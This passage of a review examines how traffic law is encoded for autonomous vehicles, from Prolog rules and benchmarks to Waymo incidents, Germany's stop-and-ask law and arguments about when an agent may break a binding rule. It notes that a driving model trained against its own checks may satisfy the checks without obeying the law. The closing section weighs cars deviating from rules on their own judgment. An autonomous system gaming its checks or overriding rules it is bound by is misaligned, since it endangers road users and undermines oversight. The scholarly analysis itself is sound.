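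Some rules include a threshold for their vague terms. Rule 226 of the UK Highway Code, on headlights, explains "seriously reduced" visibility as generally less than 100 metres. According to Manas and colleagues, Maierhofer and colleagues used court rulings and a rule of thumb to encode the German duty to keep a "sufficient" distance. The rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h and equals 1.8 seconds of travel at any speed. Yu and colleagues analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how much sideways movement typically interferes with other drivers. McLachlan and colleagues allowed for speeds 5% over the limit, to match how the police enforce it.

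All of these sources have weaknesses. Driving data show what is normal, but most drivers on a busy motorway may be following too closely. A police tolerance is a decision not to prosecute and does not permit the conduct. Court rulings carry the most authority but exist only for litigated situations.

Regulators have mostly left this choice open, so the manufacturer often has to make it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which covers UN, EU, German and UK rules for approving automated vehicles, calls for regulation to clarify even "safety" and "risk", and warns that courts may have to settle what the German rules mean. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act defines travelling "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which leaves open how low is acceptable.

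A drawback of fixing a number is that the rule becomes less flexible. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), McLachlan and colleagues contrast the vague standards that bind drivers, such as reasonable care, with the more rigid technical standards that bind manufacturers. Vague standards can accommodate unforeseen circumstances and balance competing values, but a 540-metre threshold cannot. It applies in the same way to an empty road and to one where children are getting off a bus 600 metres ahead, unless the rule includes a condition about buses.

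Specific advice can sometimes stand in for a vague duty. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* presents RoTRA, a program with 313 Prolog rules based on the Highway Code. Given a description of the scene, it returns a list of actions labelled "must" or "should". One "must" is to be considerate to other road users, but the program doesn't define "considerate". In a simple simulation, a car that followed only the "must" items turned right in front of oncoming traffic, while a car that also followed the "should" items waited, and so behaved more considerately.

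### The Queensland experiment

The researchers who encoded Queensland's overtaking rules also connected them to driving data, and in 2023 they compared the system's verdicts with those of human drivers. One of the rules, Rule 143(2), applies to vehicles displaying a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign. When such a vehicle is signalling and turning right, or making a U-turn from the centre of the road, other drivers may not pass it on the right unless it is safe.

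In the team's worked example, a simulated car wants to pass a long vehicle that carries this sign and is signalling right, with two other vehicles nearby. The manoeuvre lasts 13.5 seconds, and the simulator records the scene every 0.05 seconds. The team derived 38 atoms from the five rules relevant to the manoeuvre. It stored the simulator's data in two ontologies, which are structured collections of concepts and their relations. One describes the car's behaviour, such as its speed and signals, and the other describes the road and the surrounding vehicles.

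For each atom, the team wrote database queries by hand, along with the answers that would make the atom true. Some atoms need only one query. For example, the car counts as being on a multi-lane road if its lane number is greater than 1. If that number means the lane the car occupies, the test gives the wrong answer for a car in lane 1 of a three-lane road. "Can be safely overtaken in a marked lane" needs two queries, one about whether the car is at a safe distance and one about whether it can safely change lanes. The team took the methods for both from earlier research.

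The true atoms then go to Turnip, a reasoner for defeasible deontic logic. At a randomly chosen instant, Turnip derived a prohibition on overtaking on the right because no fact established that the car had a clear view of approaching traffic. When that fact was added, overtaking was permitted. The missing fact made the car more cautious because a clear view is a condition of the permission. If the queries had instead missed the sign on the long vehicle, the prohibition in Rule 143(2) would not have applied, and the car would have been less cautious.

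To evaluate the method, the team created 40 manoeuvres, five in each of eight scenarios. In each scenario, two manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal and three were close to the system's threshold. For example, if the system calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, gaps of 1 and 20 metres were clear cases, and gaps of 9 and 11 metres were borderline. Thirty-two licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors, watched videos of the manoeuvres and judged whether each was legal, giving a reason if they thought it was illegal. Each instructor judged 20 manoeuvres and each of the other drivers judged 10, so every manoeuvre received ten verdicts.

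In the clear cases, participants agreed with the system 84% of the time on legality and 86% on the reason. In the borderline cases, both figures were about 59%. The team reasoned that agreement would ideally approach 100% in clear cases and 50% in borderline ones, and called the results promising.

The agreement in clear cases shows only that the thresholds are roughly right, because a threshold of 5 or 15 metres would give the same results for gaps of 1 and 20 metres. The borderline cases could locate the threshold more exactly, but agreement near 50% has two possible explanations. The team thinks these cases are ambiguous, but drivers might instead agree with one another on a different threshold. If they all thought the minimum was 15 metres, they would agree with the system that 9 metres is illegal and disagree with it about 11 metres, so agreement would also average 50%. Comparing the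 participants' answers with one another would distinguish the two explanations, but the study compared them only with the system's.

Drivers' opinions are also weak evidence of what the law requires. The team noted that participants understood the traffic rules differently and that some details were hard to see on video. The simulator supplied the data, so the experiment did not test perception.

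The system did not run in real time, and the team did not consider its computational performance. Looking up the rules is probably fast enough, since RoTRA answered one query in about a millisecond on a desktop computer. But RoTRA received a ready-made description of the scene, and producing that description from sensor data many times a second is likely to be harder.

### The Highway Code in Logical English

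Logical English is a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) used it to express the Highway Code's junction rules, so that people and vehicles could work from the same text. They point out that phrases such as "take extra care" may need additional rules that spell out the common sense behind them.

Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, place these rules in a system with three kinds of agent. Before it acts, the vehicle queries the rules with what it perceives and what it intends to do. Violation detectors, such as speed cameras, register only the act. A validator, like a police officer or judge, receives the detector's report and the vehicle's record of its reasoning, and decides whether a penalty is due. Detectors therefore need only measurable facts, and the validator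 can deal with vaguer questions afterwards, but the vehicle has to act on some interpretation at the time.

The sample encodings show how easily vague or awkward wording can be lost. Rule 170 advises drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road the driver is turning into or out of. The encoded version applies to any vehicle at a junction, whether or not it is turning. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The sample encoding covers the stop but omits the safe gap, the part that needs a threshold. Sartor and Wyner assume that the sensors are correct, and describe the mechanism for breaking rules as a proof of concept. They have yet to extract performance metrics from their simulations.

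### Language models that read the statute

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to translate 20 rules into Prolog. The rules come from German court decisions about the solid white line. In the best method, the model worked in four steps: identify who must do what, describe the scene in full, map it to logic, and write the code. The model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly this way, compared with 12 when it worked from examples in ordinary English and 11 when it worked from examples in simplified English. With so few rules, a lead of three is at most weak evidence that the four-step method is better.

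"Correct" here means faithful to the text. When a rule mentioned a safe distance, the model often wrote a condition called `safe_distance` without specifying a number. A lawyer might approve, since the original has no number either, but the car cannot tell whether the condition holds.

An autonomous vehicle also has to identify which provisions apply to the scene it is in. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with tags from a list of 227, such as "T-intersection". Their program retrieves a provision only if the current scene has all of its tags. Before any prompt training, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct. After the researchers trained a short prompt for each tag, the figures were 95% and 76%. Their method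 scored 0.80 on F1, which combines the two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative.

The model then derived what a car must and must not do in 5,897 recorded scenarios, which reduce to 896 distinct combinations of tags. Jian and colleagues compared the results with human-written requirements. The F1 scores based on single-word overlap were 0.73 for mandatory behaviour and 0.77 for prohibited behaviour, about twice those of the best alternatives. Word overlap is a crude test of legal accuracy, because "give way to traffic from the left" and "give way to traffic from the right" share almost every word.

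### Twenty vehicles in a field test

Jian and colleagues also turned their method into a monitor that runs onboard the vehicle and checks its movements against the derived requirements. They used it to test 20 autonomous driving systems from leading research institutions at a national competition in China. The vehicles drove on real roads among virtual road users, in 15 scenarios that the researchers designed to provoke violations. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate.

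More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, and pedestrians on marked crossings. Eighty-five percent crossed lane markings illegally, for example by driving over double solid yellow lines or changing lanes across a solid white one.

The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not measure how often the systems would break the law in ordinary traffic. They also do not describe commercial robotaxis. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects to avoid, without representing who has priority. That would explain the failures to yield, but the monitor recorded only movements, so it cannot confirm the cause inside the software.

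### Questions about combined and conflicting rules

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that interpret both images and text can apply several traffic rules at once. It has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions on the rules of five countries, and each question comes with four images from a driving simulator. Level 1 questions involve a single rule. Levels 2 to 4 combine compatible rules about fixed features such as signs (level 2), other road users (level 3), or both (level 4). At level 5 the rules conflict, typically because one requires an action that another forbids.

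Ma and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better. The best, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% of questions correctly at level 1, 69.8% at level 4 and 44.2% at level 5, where guessing would score 25%. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample from each level. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5 pro's level 5 score only to 47.4%, so poor vision explains little of the gap. Additional training on the benchmark raised one small model's score to 60.2%.

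The correct answer at level 5 depends on Ma and colleagues' priority order, which puts pedestrian safety first, then making way for emergency vehicles, then following the instructions of officers at the scene. They cite Chinese law for this order but apply it to all five countries, so a model that correctly applied another country's priorities could lose marks. The drivers' high scores suggest that this rarely matters. More surprisingly, GPT-5 pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had all approved every question and its answer while the test was being built, yet each later chose the approved answer less than half the time at level 5. Recognising a valid resolution of a conflict is evidently easier than finding one, which is a reason to be cautious about using language models to check encoded rules.

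### Training a driving model against encoded rules

Encoded rules can also shape a vehicle's behaviour during training. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that turns camera images and route instructions directly into throttle and steering commands. They first trained it to imitate an automated expert driver in a simulator. The model then generated four candidate actions for each scene, and a program predicted each action's outcome and checked it against three parts of the Highway Code: safe speed, safe following distance and priority for vulnerable road users. Training rewarded actions that passed the checks and penalised those that strayed from the expert's.

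The required following distance, $s$, shows how much interpretation such a check contains:

$$s = s_0 \cdot \max(k_1, k_2, k_3, k_4)$$

$s_0$ is the stopping distance in normal conditions, and $k_1$ to $k_4$ are multipliers for traffic, visibility, road condition and vehicle type. The formula uses only the largest multiplier, so a wet road in fog requires no more distance than the worse of the two conditions would alone. Dagda and colleagues made that choice, and describe their equations as their own numerical interpretation of the Code.

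On about 3,600 simulated test images, the share of checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The best retrained model passed every yielding check, all of which the imitation-trained model had failed. On icy roads, compliance with the speed check rose from 43.6% to 100%. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the expert's demonstrations, which did not always comply. Following distance improved only slightly.

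The same checks determined both the reward and the final scores, so the results show that the model learned to satisfy the checks. Whether it learned to obey the Highway Code depends on how well the checks capture the Code. For example, the yielding check records a violation only if the car does not start slowing down. A car that brakes briefly and then drives on in front of the pedestrian could pass the check at the moment it brakes. The evaluation was also offline, so the model's actions never affected the situations it faced next.

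### How encodings fail, and what a tester sees

Some faults produce visibly wrong behaviour, while others leave no trace in a list of violations.

| Fault | Example | What shows up in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Sartor and Wyner's version of Rule 170 omits turning | The car gives way where it need not |
| "And" in place of "or" | In Zin and colleagues' test, one method turned a lane for going straight ahead *or* left into a lane for both | The rule fails to apply in lanes that allow only one of the two |
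| Term without a measurement | `safe_distance` with no number | The rule never takes effect, and the log shows no breach |
| Lost timing | The model turned "stop until the light turns green" into a fixed ban | The car may stay put after the light changes |
| Missing priority | RoTRA does not check whether its recommended actions conflict | Contradictory instructions, but only where certain rules meet |
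| Exception too broad | In one of Sartor and Wyner's listings, any stated justification lifts the duty to stop | The car drives past stop signs and gives a reason |
| Misplaced threshold | A minimum gap of 10 metres where courts would require 15 | Clear cases pass, and the errors near the threshold all lean the same way |
| Perception error | The cameras miss a pedestrian at a crossing | The verdict fits the recorded scene but not the real one |

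A low violation count can therefore mean that the car drives lawfully or that its rules seldom apply. Testers can tell the difference by comparing how often each rule took effect with how often it should have, which requires an independent record of the scene. They can find missing conditions and swapped connectives by testing pairs of scenes that differ in one fact, such as whether the car is turning. To find missing priorities, they need scenes in which two rules apply at once, which testing the traffic code one rule at a time won't produce.

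## Handling exceptions that nobody wrote down

Testers can stage only the exceptions they have thought of. Suppose a fault leaves a traffic light stuck on red at an empty junction. The car's encoded rules have exceptions for police officers and for lights that are off, but none for a light that never changes. Defeasible deontic logic treats an exception as absent unless it can be established, so as long as the light stays red, the car correctly infers from its rules that it must stop. A human driver would wait a few minutes, decide that the light was broken and cross carefully.

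An unlisted exception can also forbid something that the written rules allow. Imagine that a car has a green light, but paramedics are treating people in the road beyond the junction. If the encoded rules don't mention emergency scenes, no rule requires the car to stay out. This kind of exception is harder to handle because the software registers no problem, so nothing prompts it to call for help as it could when a rule blocked its way at the broken light.

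### Why logic and case law do not fill the gap

As Prakken points out, nonmonotonic logic cannot recognise the need for a new exception, because it works only with rules and defeaters that somebody has already written. A superiority relation ranks existing rules, and a defeater must be written before it can block a conclusion. If no rule mentions how long a light has been red, telling the program that the light has been red for twenty minutes does not change its conclusions.

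Lawyers deal with new situations partly by comparing them with decided cases, and some programs do the same. HYPO, which Ashley described in 1990, takes the facts of a new case and generates arguments for both sides from precedents. Prakken doubts that this would help a car, which needs one reliable conclusion about how to drive rather than good arguments for each side. Statistical learning from judgments would need a known and stable set of relevant factors, many decided cases and little inconsistency between them. He finds that Dutch traffic case law does not meet these requirements, since the relevant judgments are too few and depend heavily on the details of each accident. He would still use the judgments to generate test scenarios.

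Robotaxi operators now have a potentially much larger supply of cases than the courts. Each time a car refers an unusual scene to a remote worker, the operator can record the scene and the worker's decision. These records could solve the shortage of cases, but the workers decide quickly, and some of their decisions are wrong.

### A general ban on causing danger

Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids endangering or impeding traffic and does not list the circumstances in which this applies. It overrides the detailed regulations, so driving on would be unlawful if it endangered the paramedics, even with the green light.

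Prakken warns that a rule-based program would struggle with such a broad clause, but part of it is manageable. A planner already predicts whether a path would lead to a collision, and that prediction doesn't depend on why people are standing in the road. But it misses harm that the car causes without hitting anyone. Fire officials quoted in The Austin Chronicle said that a Waymo robotaxi entered a fire scene in Austin, Texas, in October 2025, backed over a hose line and got stuck there when the line filled with pressurised water. A program that checks only for collisions might treat a flat hose as a small bump.

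The two halves of Article 5 can also conflict. At the broken light, waiting impedes the traffic behind, while crossing may endanger traffic from the side. The article forbids both and does not rank them. Prakken suggests that designers do not need to capture the full legal meaning of a vague term if they adopt a policy that complies with it. Industry and government could agree on such policies, or borrow from the guidelines insurers use to settle liability among themselves. For the broken light, the policy might be to cross at walking pace after five minutes on red if the side road is clear for 100 metres. But this policy is another written exception, and writing it requires someone to anticipate broken lights.

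A general clause must also rank above the specific rules it is meant to defeat. The Californian rule that the police applied to Google's slow car does not, because it makes an exception for slow driving "in compliance with law". A driver who holds up traffic because a specific rule requires it therefore does not breach the Californian rule. An engineer who gave a Californian car a rule copied from Article 5 would let it depart from specific rules, which the Californian rule does not authorise.

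### Necessity

Necessity is equally open-ended, but it releases drivers from duties instead of adding to them. The Dutch principle behind Prakken's example of the wounded passenger allows someone to break a criminal law when this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest.

To rely on this exception, a car would have to establish that its passenger is badly hurt, that breaking the rule is necessary to get treatment in time, and that it can cross safely. Its sensors are good at judging only the last of these. If the car took the passenger's word for the injury, some passengers would falsely report one to catch a train. The operator could have a remote worker speak to the passenger, but the worker could also call an ambulance. If the ambulance would reach the passenger before the car could reach the hospital, the car would not need to run the light.

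The doctrine suits an autonomous vehicle better when all the relevant facts are outside the vehicle. For example, a car at a red light might be able to let an ambulance through by rolling a few metres over the stop line. The car can detect the ambulance, the lack of space elsewhere and the empty junction.

Courts assess necessity afterwards, with more evidence than the car had. Prakken notes that Dutch courts seldom accept claims of exceptional circumstances, such as force majeure, in traffic cases. Force majeure is a different defence from necessity, but a manufacturer that programs its cars to rely on necessity should expect similar scrutiny.

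### The purpose of the rule

Courts sometimes set a clear rule aside because of an unwritten principle. Prakken cites a case discussed by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a man killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The court rejected the claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

A car could reason about the broken light in a similar way. Traffic lights let conflicting streams of traffic take turns. A light that never changes gives one stream no turn, so waiting at it serves no purpose, and the car may cross with care. With this reasoning, nobody has to list the ways lights can fail.

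The objection to this is that road users need to predict each other. Prakken cites the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick for the view that reasoning from first principles is undesirable in traffic, because people can coordinate safely only if the rules are clear and precise. A driver with a green light on the side road relies on others to stop at red, whatever they think the light is for.

A program can also get a rule's purpose wrong. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. A car that took the purpose to be protecting the children it can detect would drive past whenever it detected none, but the rule matters most for a child hidden by the bus and about to step out. And in some new cases, as Hart argued with his example of a toy car, lawmakers have not settled what the purpose requires. Purpose is therefore a better guide for engineers than for a car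 at a junction, because engineers can discuss it with lawyers for weeks before they write a new exception.

### Learned judgement

Language models learn from a lot of text about broken traffic lights, floods and street parties, so they may handle exceptions that no engineer encoded. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system by Cai and colleagues in which one module retrieves the traffic laws relevant to a scene and a language model interprets them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the system retrieves the applicable law and the model concludes that the car should stop. The system also distinguishes binding law from advice and explains its decision in ordinary language.

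The school bus example involves a written rule, so it doesn't show that the model can recognise an unwritten exception. Older models also did poorly on DriveCombo's conflicting rules, which is another reason for caution. A more basic worry is that a model may find an exception where there is none, which at a red light is much more dangerous than missing a real one. A designer could reduce this risk by letting the model's output make the car more cautious but allowing only a human to release the car from a rule.

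### The German stop-and-ask rule

Germany has made asking a human part of its law on driverless vehicles. Parliament added the provisions in 2021, and the Library of Congress (2021) has summarised them in English. The text in force, as printed in Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (2026), a state inspectorate's edition of the Road Traffic Act, sets out the procedure in sections 1d to 1f:

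1. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it puts itself into a minimal risk condition, which means that it stops in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to a human "technical supervisor" and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and must approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic safety.
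4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition.

The government explained its reasons in the explanatory memorandum to the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). One example is almost the same as the delivery van beside the solid line. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round the obstacle one after another, but the government did not expect early driverless vehicles to manage this alone. Other examples include a light stuck on red and a crashed car that others can pass only on the opposite side of the road.

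According to the memorandum, the manoeuvres that the supervisor approves would break a rule in the abstract but are permissible in the actual situation. On this view, the supervisor recognises an exception and nobody violates the law. The Act is less clear, because section 1e refers to a violation of traffic law, and neither section 1e nor section 1f states that the supervisor's approval makes the manoeuvre lawful.

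The German rule has the advantage of not needing a list of exceptions. The vehicle only has to recognise that every way forward would break a rule, not that a light is broken or a car has crashed. But the rule doesn't help with the paramedics beyond the green light, because the vehicle's encoded rules permit it to drive on, so it doesn't stop and ask. The procedure also takes time, and the memorandum excludes problems that arise and need resolving within moments while the vehicle is moving. The vehicle must handle those alone. Where a vehicle cannot obey the rules unaided, for instance at some level crossings without barriers, the government's solution is to leave that place out of the vehicle's approved operating area.

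Parliament's version, now in force, is more protective than the bill. The bill defined the minimal risk condition by the safety of other road users and third parties, and Parliament's version adds the vehicle's occupants. The bill also required supervisors to approve a manoeuvre as soon as the data allowed a judgement, without the condition about traffic safety.

Three incidents in the United States, where the German Act does not apply, show how asking a human can go wrong.

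### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

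The supply of human advice failed. Perception and the rules both seem to have worked, and the software already had an exception for dark signals. Requests for help normally arrive at different times, but a blackout makes them arrive together, and a small excess over what the staff can handle is enough to cause long delays. If ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 arrive every minute, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last in the queue will wait seven and a half minutes.

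Smith, a law professor, also notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars appeared to stop in junctions and active traffic lanes. Smith has long argued that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. The German definition sets one by requiring the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place. Before Waymo published its account, Smith speculated that the cars might have rejected the remote staff's recommendations. Waymo's account doesn't mention this, but it could happen under the German rule, which requires vehicles to refuse dangerous instructions.

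Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small. It is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but humans will check fewer of the cars' decisions.

### The Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. According to a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while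 the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The rule was correct and needed no exception. The car's perception was good enough to make it stop but not to identify what it had stopped for, and the human agent then gave the wrong advice. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear why the agent gave that advice.

The German safeguard might not have caught this error. It requires the vehicle to check manoeuvres that the supervisor specifies, whereas this agent supplied a fact. Once the software accepted that there was no active school bus, it stopped applying the rule, and driving on looked lawful. A safer design would accept one person's "yes", because that only keeps the car waiting. Since a "no" removes a protection for children, the car could require a second opinion before acting on it, or keep waiting while its own cameras still show what may be a stop arm.

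Human advice may not explain the other cases. The Austin Chronicle reports that by November 2025 the school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, including one while a student was still in the road. Waymo told regulators in December that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, but the January incident happened after that.

Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. A system trained to imitate the traffic on East Oltorf Street that morning would have learned to pass school buses illegally.

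### Emergency crews in Austin

At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. A Waymo car stopped across Nueces Street and blocked one of the ambulances heading to the scene, forcing it to take another route. According to CarPro, Waymo said the car was on its way to collect a passenger, found the road blocked and had begun a U-turn when it came across emergency vehicles. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer, not a remote agent, got in and drove the car out of the way. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the officer moved it less than two minutes after arriving, and local officials said the blockage did not significantly hinder the response.

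The fault probably lies in the car's fallback of stopping, since on Waymo's account the car did not drive on as if the street were clear. Stopping is a sensible default in an unfamiliar situation, but it has exceptions, including when the vehicle is standing in an ambulance's path. A stop-and-ask rule would not have prevented the harm, because stopping caused it.

Fire officials told city councillors about a second blockage a few streets away, where four or five Waymo cars had backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances behind them. Firefighters and police spent several minutes trying to direct the cars on with hand signals, but the cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance. A police lieutenant told the same meeting that autonomous vehicles in Austin obey traffic lights more reliably than they obey officers directing traffic, a problem the police had noted since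 July 2023.

An officer's directions are among the best-known exceptions in traffic law, so the cars failed to apply a written exception. It is not public whether the cameras missed the gestures, the software misread them or the planner found no acceptable path. A preference for lights over officers cannot fully explain the failure, because the cars stayed still through several cycles of the light.

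People outside the cars also had a chance to prevent both blockages. The city expects operators to draw a virtual boundary about 1,000 feet around a major emergency and keep their vehicles out of it. An ambulance commander said Waymo's boundary that night was significantly smaller, and city staff said it came late. Such a boundary is one of the few remedies that would work for the paramedics beyond the green light, because the car doesn't have to recognise anything, but somebody has to draw it within minutes.

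In a letter to developers in July 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", according to the letter as quoted in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. Manufacturers can therefore list many of these exceptions in advance and test for them. An opinion article, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), proposes that regulators require this and also define and log what remote helpers may authorise. The tests would need to include scenes in which the car is already in the way, because a car could pass the others by stopping but would fail these.

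## Deciding whether to comply with a rule that applies

Suppose a car is blocking an ambulance and can get out of the way only by crossing a solid line. If the traffic code has no exception for this, the car must either break the rule or hold up the ambulance. Researchers disagree about whether a car should ever choose to break a rule that applies.

### Why an agent might break a binding rule

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that an agent should sometimes break a rule that applies to it. They use Hart's example of a park where vehicles are banned, and imagine that the council enforces the ban with bollards at the gate. The bollards guarantee compliance, but they also keep out an ambulance if someone in the park has a heart attack. The council banned vehicles to protect people in the park, so keeping the ambulance out works against the ban's purpose.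 Replacing the bollards with fines might not help, because the threat of a fine discourages drivers from breaking the rule even when they should.

This account of rules comes from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. Most people, most of the time, apply principles they have already learned. Occasionally a situation makes them think a question through from scratch, and the wiser ones turn the answer into a principle they can use again. On this view, a violation can lead to an exception when someone breaks the rule for a good reason and the important features of the case later become part of the rule.

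Bench-Capon and Modgil do not separate breaking a rule from finding an exception to it, and say that lawyers and computer scientists usually discuss rule breaking under the name of defeasibility. This weakens their argument a little, because an ambulance driver who enters the park out of necessity may not have broken any rule. The example shows that an agent needs some way to reason about a rule's purpose when none of its written exceptions applies, but it doesn't prove that agents need to violate rules that bind them.

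### From values to a choice of action

Value-based reasoning has three stages. A value here is a purpose that an action can serve, such as safety or making progress along the road.

In the first stage, the agent builds a model of the situation as a set of possible states and the transitions between them. What happens on a road depends on what everyone does, so each transition is a *joint action*, made up of one action by each agent at the same moment. The agents need not be cooperating. Two drivers who crash head-on have performed a joint action. The agent then labels every transition with its effect on each value:

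$$\delta(q, q', v) \in \{+, -, =\}$$

Here $q$ is the state before the joint action, $q'$ is the state after it, and $v$ is a value. The transition promotes $v$ ($+$), demotes it ($-$) or does neither ($=$).

In the second stage, the agent works out which state it is in and what the other agents are likely to do. It has to estimate their actions because it controls only its own part of the joint action.

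In the third stage, the labels become arguments. If an action leads to a transition that promotes safety, that is an argument for the action, and if the transition demotes progress, that is an argument against it. These arguments attack one another, and a ranking of the values decides which attacks succeed. An argument $B$ that attacks $A$ defeats it unless the value behind $A$ ranks strictly higher:

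$$B \text{ defeats } A \iff B \text{ attacks } A \text{ and not } \big(\mathit{val}(A) \succ \mathit{val}(B)\big)$$

Two agents can agree on every fact and still choose differently because they rank values differently. Each ranking gives exactly one set of winning arguments, as long as no arguments with the same value attack each other in a cycle. The superiority relation in defeasible logic also resolves conflicts, but it ranks rules instead of values. A ranking of values can also settle a choice between actions that no rule mentions.

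### Passing an obstruction

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to the British rule that drivers keep left. They describe each state with four digits. The first is 0 if the lane ahead is clear, 1 if something slow is blocking it and 2 if something stationary is. The second is 0 if there is no oncoming vehicle, 1 if there is one that can stop safely and 2 if there is one that cannot. The third is 0 if the agent's own car can stop safely and 1 if it cannot. The fourth is 0 unless there has been a collision. In state 2100, something stationary is blocking the lane, the oncoming vehicle and the agent's car can both stop safely, and there has been no collision.

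Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. They fall into a few groups:

| The car | The oncoming vehicle | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows | Does anything | The car's progress and safety, because it hits the obstruction |
| Stops | Does anything | The car's progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows | Both vehicles' progress and safety, in a head-on collision |
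| Changes lane | Stops | The oncoming vehicle's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | The oncoming vehicle's progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

If safety ranks above progress, the argument that changing lanes risks a head-on collision defeats the argument that changing lanes would get the car moving, so the car stops. If progress ranks higher, the car pulls out and relies on the oncoming driver to brake. Bench-Capon and Modgil call that reckless and expect most people to wait.

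Without the oncoming vehicle, the state is 2000 and the argument about a head-on collision no longer has any support. Stopping still demotes progress, and driving on the pavement might still hurt someone, but changing lane demotes no value. The car should therefore break the rule by moving into the empty lane rather than onto the pavement, however unlikely it is that anyone is walking there.

This reasoning gives no weight to the rule itself. The only values are progress and safety, so the argument "do not change lane, because it is illegal" has no effect on the car's decision. By the same reasoning, the car would drive through a red light at any junction that looked empty. A designer could add respect for the law as another value, but the method uses only the order of the values, not how much of each is at stake. If respect for the law ranks above progress, the car will wait behind a parked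 van until the van moves, and if it ranks below, the rule will never stop the car when breaking it would allow progress. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave the degree to which an action promotes or demotes a value to future work.

The example also does not work through state 2210, in which neither vehicle can stop. Whatever the car does then puts someone at risk, so the ranking would have to order the safety of its occupants, the people in the other vehicle and the pedestrians. The example treats these as separate values but does not rank them against each other.

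### When a deviation is legitimate

A ranking of values determines which reason takes priority, but not which reasons should count. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, look for criteria in philosophy and case law. One of their examples of a dubious deviation is Tesla's "assertive" driving mode, which let cars pass stop signs without stopping completely.

The possible reasons for deviating from a traffic rule can be grouped by whom or what the deviation serves. A car might serve its passenger's interests by driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash that could injure the passenger. It might serve the passenger's values by switching off its headlights at night so that nosy neighbours can't see when the passenger comes home. It might serve the public interest by blocking a merging car that would otherwise get in an ambulance's way. It might also obstruct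 a foreign dignitary in protest.

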